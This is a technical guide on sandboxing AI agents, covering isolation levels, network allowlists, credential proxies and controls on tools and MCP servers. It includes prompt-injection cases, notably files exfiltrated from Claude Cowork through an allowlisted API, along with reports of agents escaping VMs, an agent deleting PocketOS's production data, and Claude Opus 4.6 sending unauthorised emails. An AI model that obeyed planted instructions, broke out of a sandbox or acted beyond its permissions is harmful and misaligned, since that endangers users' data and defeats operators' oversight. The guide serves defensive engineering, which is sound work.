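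Firms often save money by promising sandboxes more memory than the host has, on the assumption that the sandboxes won't all need it at once. This is riskier with VMs. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent's memory use jumps when a tool runs and falls while the model is thinking, but the host may not get the memory back. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded when Firecracker sandboxes with overlapping jumps shared a host with 8 to 16 GB of memory and no software to control its use.

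Judging by DeepSeek's production figures, 2 GB per session seems reasonable. Its machines average about 1.6 TB of memory, and Huang and colleagues report that one machine runs stably with 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers, which is 2 GB per microVM or 0.5 GB per container. The microVMs and containers run different kinds of task, so the extra kernel probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

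Several techniques reduce the memory that VMs need, but some weaken the isolation. DeepSeek cut peak memory by 40.2% in a test by letting VMs share one cached copy of common files. Tide cut memory use by 34% to 45%, partly by moving the memory of waiting agents to disk. The Firecracker paper advises against both file sharing and swapping memory to disk on machines whose customers don't trust each other, because small timing differences can reveal what another VM is doing. DeepSeek has less reason to worry because it runs its own training jobs, but the spreadsheet firm has competing customers and should buy the extra memory.

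Processor time is easier to share. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of the capacity they had requested, because they spent so long waiting for the model.

The number of sandboxes the firm also needs to keep ready in advance is the rate at which sessions start multiplied by the time a sandbox takes to prepare. With one session every 14 seconds and a start-up time under a second, one spare is plenty. If 50 customers arrived within a minute and each sandbox took 17.4 seconds to prepare, the firm would need about 15.

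### How well the boundaries hold

The evidence on each level's overhead is much better than the evidence on how well it isolates code. The most useful experiment would be to run the same attacks against badly configured and hardened versions of each sandbox and count the failures. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconfigurations and software bugs have both let agents escape from containers and VMs, but it does not count how often each was the cause. Podala Narasimha reports no attack-success figures and proposes experiments to obtain them. The ranking of the levels therefore rests mainly on how they work and on companies' experience of running them.

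Huang and colleagues describe an agent that accidentally crashed the kernel while searching every file on its system for a piece of text. The search reached a special system file and triggered a bug. When sandboxes share a kernel, a crash like this stops all of them. DeepSeek limits the damage by running its containers inside VMs, so a crash affects only the containers in one VM. The spreadsheet firm could do the same with one VM per customer, which would protect customers from each other but not a customer's sessions from one another.

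Amazon began using Firecracker for Lambda, its service for short programs, in 2018, and by 2020 Firecracker was handling trillions of requests a month for outside customers. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products had been dependable, but that a network proxy it wrote itself had failed. Both companies have an interest in presenting their systems as safe, and neither says how many skilled attackers tried to break them. Still, Anthropic's experience suggests that a firm should use an established boundary and focus its own testing on whatever it builds around that boundary.

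Tests with GPT-5.6-Cyber suggest that ordinary virtual machines (VMs) don't adequately isolate agents skilled at finding security flaws, according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026). A firm that relies on VMs therefore has to patch the host's kernel and the hypervisor quickly, as well as the guest. It should remove every virtual device the agent doesn't need, or use a microVM built without them, and keep its most valuable systems on separate hardware. If the harness and its keys are on another machine, code that breaks out of a VM can't read them from the host's memory.

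Abdollahi and colleagues propose a stronger design for when the host may be compromised. The agent runs in one VM, and a second VM checks all its network and file requests. Security features in the processor protect the second VM from both the agent and the host. In their prototype, file performance fell by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. The prototype ran on a development board, so most firms can't yet buy it as a product.

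A separate kernel does not protect anything the firm puts inside the sandbox. gVisor's guide notes that an attacker who breaks into a sandboxed database already has the data and does not need to break out of the sandbox. Likewise, an attacker who gets into a sandbox containing a customer's spreadsheet has the spreadsheet, whatever the level of isolation.

### Comparing the levels

Process sandboxes remain the lightest option for code in any language. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one built for agents, with a goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds. It argues that containers and microVMs add too much overhead for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

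| Level | What code must defeat to reach the host | What breaks or slows down | Start-up and extra memory | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language runtime, such as WebAssembly | The runtime, then any process sandbox around it | Ordinary Linux programs don't run | No kernel to boot | Short calculations with a few known packages |
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, or a gap in the rules | Some tools need exceptions | Under 10 ms as a design goal, almost no memory | A developer's own project |
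| Hardened container | The host's kernel, or a bad setting | Little on Linux | About 1 second with Docker, no extra kernel | Trusted code, or a disposable machine |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the Gofer or a permitted host call | Some programs fail, and file-heavy work slows | About 1.1 seconds with Docker, 15 MB | Strangers' code on ordinary cloud servers |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor or virtual machine monitor, then any jailer | No graphics processors in Firecracker, and slower disk and network access | About 0.15 seconds to boot, 3 MB plus the guest kernel | Strangers' code from many customers |
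| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor or virtual machine monitor, with more devices to attack | Fewer programs fail, but each VM needs more memory | About 0.3 to over 1 second to boot, 131 MB with QEMU plus the guest system | Desktop agents and other operating systems |

The choice should depend first on who supplies the input. If a developer gives the agent their own project and mostly familiar packages, a process sandbox or a hardened container is usually enough. If strangers supply files, requests or code, the developer should assume some of it is hostile.

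When an agent handles hostile input, whether its code needs its own kernel depends on what else is on the host. A container is acceptable on a disposable machine that serves one customer and holds no valuable credentials. If the machine also holds another customer's data, the harness or an employee's files, the code should run in gVisor or a VM. A microVM is better where the host supports it and the agent needs full Linux compatibility. gVisor is the practical alternative on ordinary cloud servers, if the agent's packages work in it.

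The more capable the model, the less the developer should rely on any one boundary. If an agent can find unknown flaws in software, even its microVM should run on a machine with no valuable credentials and no route to important systems. Planning for the next model as well as the current one is safer, because a developer can change the model with one line of code but may need months to move the sandbox to other hardware.

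If the spreadsheet firm hosts the code itself, it should give each session a microVM, start it from a snapshot with pandas already loaded, and keep the harness on a different server. If it can't get machines that run microVMs, it should use gVisor and put each large customer on a separate server. If it stays with its provider's hosted sandbox, the provider chooses the isolation level, and the firm should ask which level separates its sessions from other customers'.

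## Limiting files, network access and credentials

A microVM isolates code from the host, but the firm still has to give that code a spreadsheet, and often network access and credentials for other services. If the code is hostile, it can use everything it receives. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control of outbound network traffic "contains the process, not its consequences."

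The firm has to limit files, network access and credentials together, because a gap in one can undo the other two. If it blocks the network but mounts a folder with every customer's uploads, the code can't contact the stranger's server, but it can print a competitor's payroll. The harness passes that output to the model, which may repeat it to the customer who asked. If the folder also holds a script that the host runs every night, the code can add a command to the script that will run outside the sandbox with the host's network access. Anthropic gives similar reasons for pairing file and network limits in Claude Code.

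Suppose the firm limits files and network access but puts its reporting token in the sandbox. The code can print the token, and anyone who sees it can use it from their own computer, where the firm's rules don't apply.

### Mounting only the session's files

The firm should mount the folder for session 4812, not the parent folder that holds every session's upload. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer writes a manifest listing the files, folders and outside storage that a new workspace starts with. The SDK rejects any path that would put an entry outside the workspace. It can't check whether the developer picked the right source, so OpenAI advises mounting only the inputs the agent should use.

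The developer also decides what code may do with each folder, for example by choosing one of Cowork's three modes. Anthropic lets company administrators restrict which folders can be shared.

| Mode | What code can do | What a mistake can destroy | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read and copy files | Nothing in the folder | Original documents |
| Read-write without delete | Also add and overwrite files | The contents of existing files | A user's own folder, with a backup |
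| Read-write | Also delete files | Everything in the folder | Temporary work |

The spreadsheet firm can mount the upload read-only and add an empty, writable folder for results. The agent then can't change the original by mistake, and every file in the results folder is new. The harness should still treat those files as untrusted, because a spreadsheet can contain formulas or macros that run when somebody opens it. OpenAI recommends reviewing files before moving them out of the sandbox.

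Any program outside the sandbox that opens files for the agent also has to handle symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and most programs follow it automatically. Suppose the harness accepts any path that begins with the session's folder. If a link in that folder points to `keys.env` on the host, the link's path passes the check and the harness opens the keys. The harness must first find the final path the link leads to and then check that path.

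Code could still change the link after the check but before the file is opened. On Linux, a program can avoid this with the system call `openat2`, which can make the kernel refuse any path that leads outside a chosen folder. For the results folder, a simpler rule is for the harness to wait until the session's code has stopped and then reject every link, because a report doesn't need any.

Some harnesses also read their own settings from the folder they are about to work in. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait to process a project's settings until the user trusts the project. It advises other developers to treat a project the user opens with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

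### A clean start and a fixed end

Each session needs a fresh workspace as well as its own sandbox. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in a memory file or a shared folder reloads every time the agent starts.

A developer can accidentally reuse an old workspace. OpenAI's Agents SDK applies the manifest only when it creates a new session. If the application passes in a running session or saved state, the SDK continues with the files already there. The spreadsheet firm doesn't need to resume sessions, so its harness should never pass in either one.

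A new container may also reuse disk space. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its Containers service could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk. Researchers at Accomplish found the flaw, and Cloudflare has since fixed it. If the spreadsheet firm gives each microVM a virtual disk, it has to clear the space before another session receives it, or encrypt each session's disk with a key that it deletes afterwards.

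The hardened container limits each session to one processor, 2 GB of memory, 100 processes and 1 GB of temporary space. The firm still has to choose time limits. OpenAI gives an example of a hosted container that expires after 20 minutes without activity. An idle limit like this removes abandoned containers, but the firm also needs a limit on total time for sessions that stay busy.

Suppose 1% of the firm's sessions, or 20 a day, get stuck and each holds 2 GB. With no time limit, they would hold 40 GB after one day and 200 GB after five, twice the 100 GB that the firm's average of 50 open sessions can use. If the harness stopped every session after 30 minutes, only one or two stuck sessions would be open at a time. A normal session lasts 12 minutes, so few customers would notice the limit. A separate limit of two minutes per command would stop most stuck programs sooner.

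### Starting with no network

The safest default for a sandbox's network is no access, with each destination added for a reason. OpenAI's hosted shell starts with no access, as do Docker's sandboxes, except on older Docker accounts, which still allow everything by default. Vercel's sandboxes start with unrestricted access to the public internet, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. E2B's *Internet access* describes the same default.

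The two open products also interpret similar rules differently.

| | Vercel | E2B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule allows an address and another denies it | The denial wins | The permission wins |
| The developer sends an empty policy | The firewall blocks everything | The update clears all earlier rules |
| The policy allows only certain domains | Code can look up only those names | A public name server stays reachable |

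Moving a policy from one to the other could therefore allow network access that the policy used to block. Wildcards also differ, with `*.example.com` covering one level of subdomain in Docker's rules but every level on Vercel and E2B.

With OpenAI, an administrator sets an allowlist of domains for the whole organisation. The developer then names the domains that a particular container needs, and OpenAI rejects the request if any of them is missing from the organisation's list. A container whose request names no domains gets no network access, whatever the organisation's list allows.

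Suppose the spreadsheet firm's coding team needs GitHub and its spreadsheet agent needs Python packages. The administrator allows `github.com`, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, and the spreadsheet agent's requests list only the last two. A programmer's mistake in one of those requests could give the agent access to GitHub, but not to the rest of the internet.

An allowlist works only if code cannot bypass the program that enforces it. Setting a proxy's address in an environment variable isn't enough, because code can ignore the variable and connect directly. The hardened container prevents this by having no network access except a socket that leads to the proxy. Vercel runs its firewall on the host and redirects outgoing connections through it, so even code with administrator rights inside the microVM can't switch it off.

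### Name lookups and cloud metadata

Before a program connects to `pypi.org`, it queries a name server for the site's numerical address. If that server has no stored answer, it forwards the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. Code can therefore send data to the owner by hiding it in the name it looks up. A firewall that blocks every connection but permits lookups still lets code send data out slowly.

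Vercel's strictest setting also blocks DNS lookups. But if a Vercel policy allows only IP address ranges and no domains, code can look up any name, even when the ranges cover only private networks. Code in the hardened container can't make DNS lookups. It gives the site's name to the proxy, which should check the name against the allowlist before looking it up.

A sandbox on a rented cloud server also needs to block access to the cloud company's metadata service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run one at the address 169.254.169.254, where programs on a server can request details about that server. If the customer has given the server permission to use other cloud services, the reply can include a working credential, so code in the sandbox could obtain one even if nobody put it there.

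A list of approved domains excludes this address, but a rule that permits all IP addresses would allow it. The firm should explicitly block both the address and its own internal network, and give the servers that run sandboxes as few cloud permissions as possible. On E2B, blocking the address has no effect if a broader rule allows it. The proxy also has to check which address each approved domain resolves to, because whoever controls the domain can point it at an internal address. Tuttle says Vercel's firewall checks both the domain and the address.

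### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Claude Cowork had a virtual machine, a restricted folder and an allowlist, and an outside party still found a way to get files out. Cowork needs to call Anthropic's API, so its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`. In the case reported to Anthropic, the user's shared folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them through Anthropic's Files API with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

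Keeping the user's credentials out of the VM made no difference, because the attacker had supplied a key. The VM's isolation worked, and the only part that failed was the proxy Anthropic had built itself.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the VM that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that VM's session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves.

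Anthropic put the check in the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. But a proxy inside the VM may be easier to tamper with if hostile code gains administrator rights there. A firm that runs its own sandboxes can avoid this trade-off by giving each session a separate connection to a proxy on the host. The connection identifies the session that sent each request, and code in the sandbox can't alter the proxy.

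Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because code can use every function available at an allowed domain. The spreadsheet agent needs only `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` to download packages. A wildcard for all `pypi.org` subdomains would also allow access to the address where anyone with an account can upload packages.

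OpenAI tells developers to allow only domains that attackers can't use to receive data, but its sample policy includes `github.com`, where anyone can open an account and store files. Before adding a domain, a developer should check whether an attacker with an account there could receive data. Many customers share the same cloud storage service, so Tuttle recommends allowing one storage area instead of the whole cloud network.

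### Checking more than the destination

The Cowork proxy missed the attacker's key because it checked only the destination, and many firewalls have the same limitation. Programs encrypt most web traffic, but the site's name usually travels unencrypted at the start of the connection. Vercel's firewall normally compares that name with the allowlist and passes on allowed connections without decrypting them, so it doesn't check the account, the page or the data.

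Vercel and E2B both warn that permission to contact one site can let a request reach another, because many sites may share the same servers. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing domains whose servers host no other sites.

For a stricter check, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate, which the code accepts because the developer has set the sandbox to trust it. The proxy then reads each request, checks whether it is allowed, and if so encrypts it again for the real site. Vercel creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. With decryption, the spreadsheet firm could allow downloads from the package source and refuse every other type of request.

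Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let data leave through an approved server. As of 13 October, Vercel had no fix and had told the researchers it needed time to find one.

The firm can also limit when a destination is available. Tuttle suggests opening the package source during set-up, closing it before generated code runs, briefly opening a destination for the results, and then blocking everything. This works well for a build that needs the same packages every time, but less well for the spreadsheet agent, because many sessions load new packages after the first step. At the rate Sivaraman and colleagues found, closing the source early would disrupt about 616 of the firm's 2,000 daily sessions. The firm could instead open the source only when the agent asks for a package, and close it again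 after the installation.

### Adding the real key outside the sandbox

Many tasks require code to log in to a service. VentureBeat reports, without giving figures, that most companies' agents hold access tokens while running tool calls. A stolen token may still work long after the sandbox is shut down.

A proxy can add the key after the request has left the sandbox. OpenAI calls its version domain secrets, and it works like this:

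1. The developer's request to OpenAI gives a domain, a name such as `API_KEY`, and the real key.
2. Code in the container sees only the placeholder `$API_KEY` and writes it where the key would go.
3. The code's request passes through a proxy beside the container. If the destination is the approved domain, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.
4. The service receives an ordinary authenticated request.

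If the code sends the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger gets only the text `$API_KEY`. However, a service that repeats a request's headers in its reply would send the real key back into the sandbox unless the proxy removed it. OpenAI's example calls httpbin.org, a public test site designed to repeat headers, though the key in the example is a dummy. A developer should check what the chosen service returns, including in its error messages.

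Other providers vary the design. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proxy that attaches the key to a plain request, so the code doesn't need a placeholder. E2B's proxy can insert a newly created token into each matching request. E2B also warns against broad wildcards, because a key attached to `*.com` would go to every .com site the code contacts.

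The proxy can check the operation before it adds the key. In Claude Code on the web, the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When Claude sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks that credential and confirms, for example, that the change is going to the permitted branch. It attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass.

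If the spreadsheet firm's Python had to post results directly, a Vercel policy could restrict it in a similar way:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "reports.example.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "startsWith": "/v1/results/" },
          "method": ["POST"]
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer SESSION_TOKEN" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
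    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule adds the token only when code submits a result. The last rule, which is easy to forget, refuses all other requests. Without it, those requests would still reach the reporting service without the firm's token, and an attacker's own key might work there. The first rule also replaces any key the code has put in the same header. If the service accepts keys only in that header, this would block the method used against Cowork.

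The rules that control where a key can be sent need as much protection as the key itself. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let a previously approved add-on redirect developers' real keys to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

### Short-lived tokens and their limits

A proxy can't always add the key. Vercel's can't for connections to PostgreSQL databases, for example. The code then needs a real credential. The developer should create one for that session alone, allow it only the necessary operations, and have it expire no later than the session. If someone steals it 20 minutes into a 30-minute session, they have at most 10 minutes to use it. Cowork's VM gets a token of this kind, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's own login.

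Developers also have to keep secrets out of saved workspaces. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets them supply environment variables in the manifest and mark sensitive ones as temporary, so that the SDK doesn't save them with the session. OpenAI advises against putting credentials in prompts, task files or the agent's instructions.

Neither method prevents misuse of a service that the code is allowed to use. The proxy will add the firm's token to a report whether or not the report is correct. Hostile code can also read everything the token permits, or make thousands of requests that the firm must pay for. All of these will appear in the logs as successful, authorised requests. Preventing such misuse requires limits in the service or in the tool that calls it.

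### The spreadsheet agent's complete policy

| Grant | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| This session's spreadsheet, read-only | The code has to analyse it | The code can read all of it, and hidden instructions may mislead the model |
| Python, pandas and other installed software, read-only | Most sessions need them | An old package may contain known flaws |
| 1 GB of temporary space, cleared after the session | The code needs room for new packages and intermediate files | One command can leave a file that affects later commands |
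| An empty results folder, with no links allowed | The harness collects tables and charts from it | The files may contain false figures or harmful formulas |
| Downloads from `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, through the proxy | Some sessions need extra packages | A package may be malicious, and a request can carry a little data to the package source |
| Printed output, up to a fixed length | The model needs it to answer the customer | Anything the code prints goes to the model's provider |
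| The `submit_report` tool, which runs in the firm's application | The agent has to post its results | The agent can submit a false report, or put private data in it |
| One processor, 2 GB of memory and 100 processes | The analysis needs computing power | Large files may fail, and one customer could open many sessions |
| 30 minutes per session and two minutes per command | Normal sessions last 12 minutes | The harness may stop a slow but legitimate job |

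The sandbox holds no credentials, since the firm's application keeps the reporting token and the package source doesn't require a login. Customers may have typed passwords into their spreadsheets, however, and the policy protects those only as well as the rest of the file. The sandbox and the proxy block everything the table doesn't list, including other sessions' files, name lookups by the code, the metadata address and the firm's internal network. If the firm uses its model provider's hosted sandbox, the provider will set some of the limits, such as memory, and the firm has to check that it can set the others.

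With this policy, an attacker who controls one session can read one customer's spreadsheet instead of a day's 2,000 uploads. Access to the package source is the riskiest network grant, because it brings in strangers' code and gives the sandbox its only connection to the internet. Tuttle mentions a trusted package service that became a relay for data. The firm could reduce both risks by running its own copy of the package collection, limited to packages it has checked. The sandbox would then need no route to the internet, but customers whose analysis needed an unusual package would have to wait for someone to approve it.

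## Controlling tools whose effects go beyond the sandbox

The spreadsheet agent's `submit_report` tool changes a record that the firm's staff rely on. The sandbox cannot block that change without making the tool useless, and it cannot check whether a report is true. Every tool that acts on an outside system has the same problem. To limit the damage from a wrong request, the developer has to add controls to the tool's code and to the service that receives the request.

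### Authorised requests that cause harm

Suppose a company gives an agent tools for sending email, updating customer records, paying suppliers and deploying software. The agent's code runs in a well-configured microVM. But when the model calls one of these tools, the company's application carries out the request with the company's credentials, which affects a system that the microVM does not protect.

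| Request | A wrong request that the tool permits | Chance of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Attaches one customer's contract to a message for another | Almost none once somebody has read it |
| Update customer records | Overwrites 500 addresses | A backup restores them, but may erase later changes |
| Pay a supplier | Pays the same invoice twice | The supplier has to return the money |
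| Deploy software | Releases a version that charges the wrong price | The old version can return in minutes, but the wrong charges remain |

An agent can make mistakes with tools that act outside the sandbox even without an attacker or a flaw in the sandbox. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission when pushed to pursue a goal, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

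A logged-in browser can give an agent more power than all four tools. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to identify the user. The website usually can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. If the user has logged in to the company's bank account, the agent can do almost anything the account allows, including things that no tool description mentions. The company could run the browser in a virtual machine and allow only the bank's website, but the agent could still make real payments there.

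Few websites offer a cookie that works for only one operation, so the company has to restrict the account itself. It can give the agent its own account with few permissions, use a fresh browser profile with only that login, and have a person confirm each payment. The agent should not share the user's everyday browser. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that browsers built into five AI coding tools had flaws that could expose credentials to malicious pages. If the service has an API, a dedicated tool is usually safer than a browser, because the developer can limit what its token permits and check its arguments.

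### Narrow tokens and read-only access

A token can permit more than developers think. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a token for adding and removing web domains at its hosting company, Railway. The token could also delete stored data. A coding agent found it and used it to delete much of PocketOS's live data in nine seconds, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. PocketOS's founder said Railway had given no warning that the token could do more than manage domains.

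Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway did not ask for confirmation and that the deletion included recent backups. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway restored the lost data from off-site backups. A developer can guard against such losses by using a test account to check that the token does not allow operations it shouldn't, and by keeping backups where no credential available to the agent can delete them.

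The wrong person can use even a correctly scoped token. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

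Podala Narasimha recommends a token that identifies both the user and the agent and permits only what both may do. If a junior employee can view invoices but not pay them, the agent can't pay them while working for that employee. The token gives less protection when the user is the finance director, who may be allowed to do everything the agent can.

For databases, the company can create a role (an account with its own permissions) that can read the orders table but can't write to any table. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to live data. But an agent hijacked by prompt injection can still read every row the role covers, and a badly written query can slow the database for everyone. In PostgreSQL, the role may also be able to change a table by calling a stored function, a small program inside the database, because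 some of these functions run with their owner's permissions.

MCP lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, and the harness can use these labels to determine when to ask for confirmation. Unlike a read-only role, a read-only label does not restrict what the tool can do. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) calls the labels hints and warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. GitHub's read-only mode is the closest example of such labels being used in a real product, and about 17% of users have turned it on.

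### Checks, limits and undo

It is hard to tell from a tool's name how much harm a call can do. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program run on a company's servers. Raising the number from three to five is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. A check on the tool's arguments can allow the first change and refuse the second. Podala Narasimha applies this check both in a gateway that handles tool calls and in Kubernetes itself, so Kubernetes still checks requests from code that bypasses the gateway with a stolen token.

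For payments, the model should pick a supplier from an approved list, and the application should look up the bank account. A hidden instruction then can't insert an attacker's account number. It can still make the agent pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, because every argument in that request is valid.

**Limits on spending and frequency** cap the total damage from valid requests. If a company limits each payment to $500 but sets no daily total, 100 payments could cost it $50,000. A daily limit of $2,000 would cap each day's loss at that amount, although the losses could continue for several days before anyone notices. The company can also stop the agent automatically after repeated failures and pass the task to a person. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker. Frequency limits do little when a single call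 can do the damage, as with the deletion at PocketOS.

Repeated calls can also do harm by accident. If the connection fails after the agent requests a payment, the harness may have no record of whether the payment went through, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. The July 2026 version of MCP makes repeated calls more common. According to TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, a tool can now pause to ask a person for an answer, and the harness then sends the original call again. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that MCP does not itself stop a repeated call from acting twice. The usual fix is for the application to give each intended payment an identifier and for the payment service to make only one payment per identifier.

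**Staging** adds a step between the agent's request and its full effect. Podala Narasimha divides tools into those that observe, those that propose and those that act, and recommends that every tool that acts also have a version that only proposes. The agent can then save an email as a draft, prepare a payment without sending it, or suggest a software change for a person to merge. The company can also deploy new software to 1% of customers first and watch for errors. Staging works only if somebody examines the proposal or the early results, and they can still miss a subtle error.

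Undoing changes helps when a mistake gets through, but it may restore only part of what changed. Suppose the agent overwrites 500 addresses at 9:00 and somebody notices at noon. Restoring the whole database to its state before the overwrite would erase three hours of new orders. If the database keeps the old version of each record, the company can restore only the addresses, but it can't recall parcels that have already gone to the wrong addresses.

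### Human approval for irreversible actions

Since people approve most routine requests, the company should require approval only for actions that it can't reverse or that could cause serious harm if wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Its examples of such actions include resetting systems and deleting critical records. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many payment and deployment agents even if a person approved their actions.

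The approver needs to see what the tool call will do. For a payment, the application should show the recipient and amount from the call itself, because a prompt-injected model could describe a harmful payment as harmless. Podala Narasimha also ties each approval to a hash of the tool's name and arguments, and gives the approval an expiry time. If a person approves $200 and the agent then changes the amount to $2,000, the hash no longer matches and the application refuses the payment.

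Approval fails when the details are accurate but the person can't judge them. An accounts clerk may approve a payment that shows the correct amount and supplier without knowing that the invoice is forged. An agent can also avoid an approval threshold by splitting a task. If payments over $1,000 need approval, ten payments of $200 would not trigger a review, so the rule should cover the total paid to each supplier over a period.

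### Where MCP servers run

Local MCP servers run on the same computer as the harness. Many run directly on the host because they need access to something there, such as a database or a desktop program. A sandbox that covers only shell commands, like the one in Claude Code, does not restrict these servers.

Anthropic moved Cowork's local servers out of its virtual machine partly because some of them need to reach something on the host and partly to make auditing and updates easier. Only the servers with that need have to run on the host. A server that converts documents, for example, could run in a sandbox with access to one folder. Moving all the servers made Cowork consistent with Anthropic's existing desktop application, but a faulty or malicious server can now use everything the user's account can.

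Anthropic considers local tools easier to trust than remote ones because a user can read the code and pin the version, which means refusing any other version. Pinning works only if the software enforces it. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that four major coding agents did not verify that a plugin's installed code matched the pinned version.

The operator of a remote server can change the server after a user approves it. According to the NSA, an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a notice for changes to a server's list of tools, but each server declares whether it will send one.

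The harness can store a hash of every tool's description at approval and block the server if a description changes. Podala Narasimha recommends this check, which would catch a new instruction hidden in a description. It would not catch an operator who keeps the description but changes the tool's program, for instance to save a copy of every document the tool receives.

Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory and advises users to try any others with fake data first. But a trial may miss a server that behaves well at first. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use. The customer can't sandbox a remote server, so the more dependable protection is to limit what the agent sends it and what its credentials permit. The NSA prefers local servers for private data.

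The risk also depends on which tools the agent uses together. A tool that searches email may be safe alone. If the same agent also reads web pages and sends messages, an instruction on a page could lead it to find a private email and send it to a stranger. The Model Context Protocol project suggests blocking tools with outside connections once a session has read private data. An agent that answers customers' emails would need an exception for replies, perhaps limited to the original sender.

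### A sandbox for each tool

The NSA recommends using the operating system's controls to isolate each tool, whereas Anthropic treats Cowork's local servers like other installed software. Suppose an agent uses one local server to convert PDFs and another to query a database. If both run under the user's account, a malicious PDF that exploits a flaw in the converter could expose the database password. Running each server in its own sandbox would limit the converter to reading the PDF.

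| | Own sandbox | Installed software |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The files, sites and credentials that the developer grants | Usually everything the user's account can reach |
| If the tool is malicious | It can misuse its own grants | It can also read other tools' credentials and may alter the harness |
| After an update | The old limits still apply | The new version gets the same broad access |
| Work for the developer | A policy for each tool, with repairs when one breaks | Reviewing the code and choosing whom to trust |

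Installation alone is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Pirch and colleagues cite hundreds of malicious third-party skills that the scanning service VirusTotal documented in February 2026. A skill is a package of instructions for an agent, and can include programs.

A separate sandbox is the better default for third-party tools and for any tool that opens files from strangers. Anthropic's standalone sandbox program can wrap a single MCP server. Treating a tool as installed software makes sense when the company wrote or reviewed it and it needs broad access to the host anyway. In either case, a database MCP server can delete records if its database role allows it.

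### Host programs that act on the agent's files

An agent can affect the host without calling an outside tool if a trusted program outside the sandbox later follows instructions in a project file the agent changed. For example, a build file lists the commands that turn source code into a finished program. If a prompt injection causes the agent to change those commands and the developer then builds the project on the host, the changed commands run with the developer's full access. The sandbox allows the edit because the developer wants the agent to change project files.

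A project can contain such instructions before the agent starts. The three Claude Code flaws that let downloaded projects run commands without consent are examples. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a settings file, which can define commands that run automatically, before it showed the trust prompt. Since the fix, it waits until the user accepts the prompt, but this protects only users who correctly judge whether to trust the project.

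Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), working for the security company Pillar, found the same class of problem in four coding tools besides Anthropic's product (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*).

One defence is to stop the agent from writing to files that can start programs. Anthropic's standalone sandbox blocks writes to shell start-up files, Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) and some of the files that Claude Code loads. Such a list will always have gaps, because each new editor extension or build tool may read another file. Blocking writes to every file that can contain commands would also stop a coding agent from doing much of its job.

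It is safer to build and test the agent's work in the sandbox too. The developer can then copy out only the reviewed changes. Automatic test systems also need a sandbox, since many run proposed code before a person has read it, sometimes with access to deployment credentials. After an unattended run, Anthropic advises reviewing every path the agent could write to.

The spreadsheet firm faces a smaller version of this problem. If its application makes a preview of each chart, an image program on the firm's server opens a file that hostile code may have written. The firm should run that program in a separate sandbox, with the chart as its only input and the preview as its only output.

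### Controls for the reporting service

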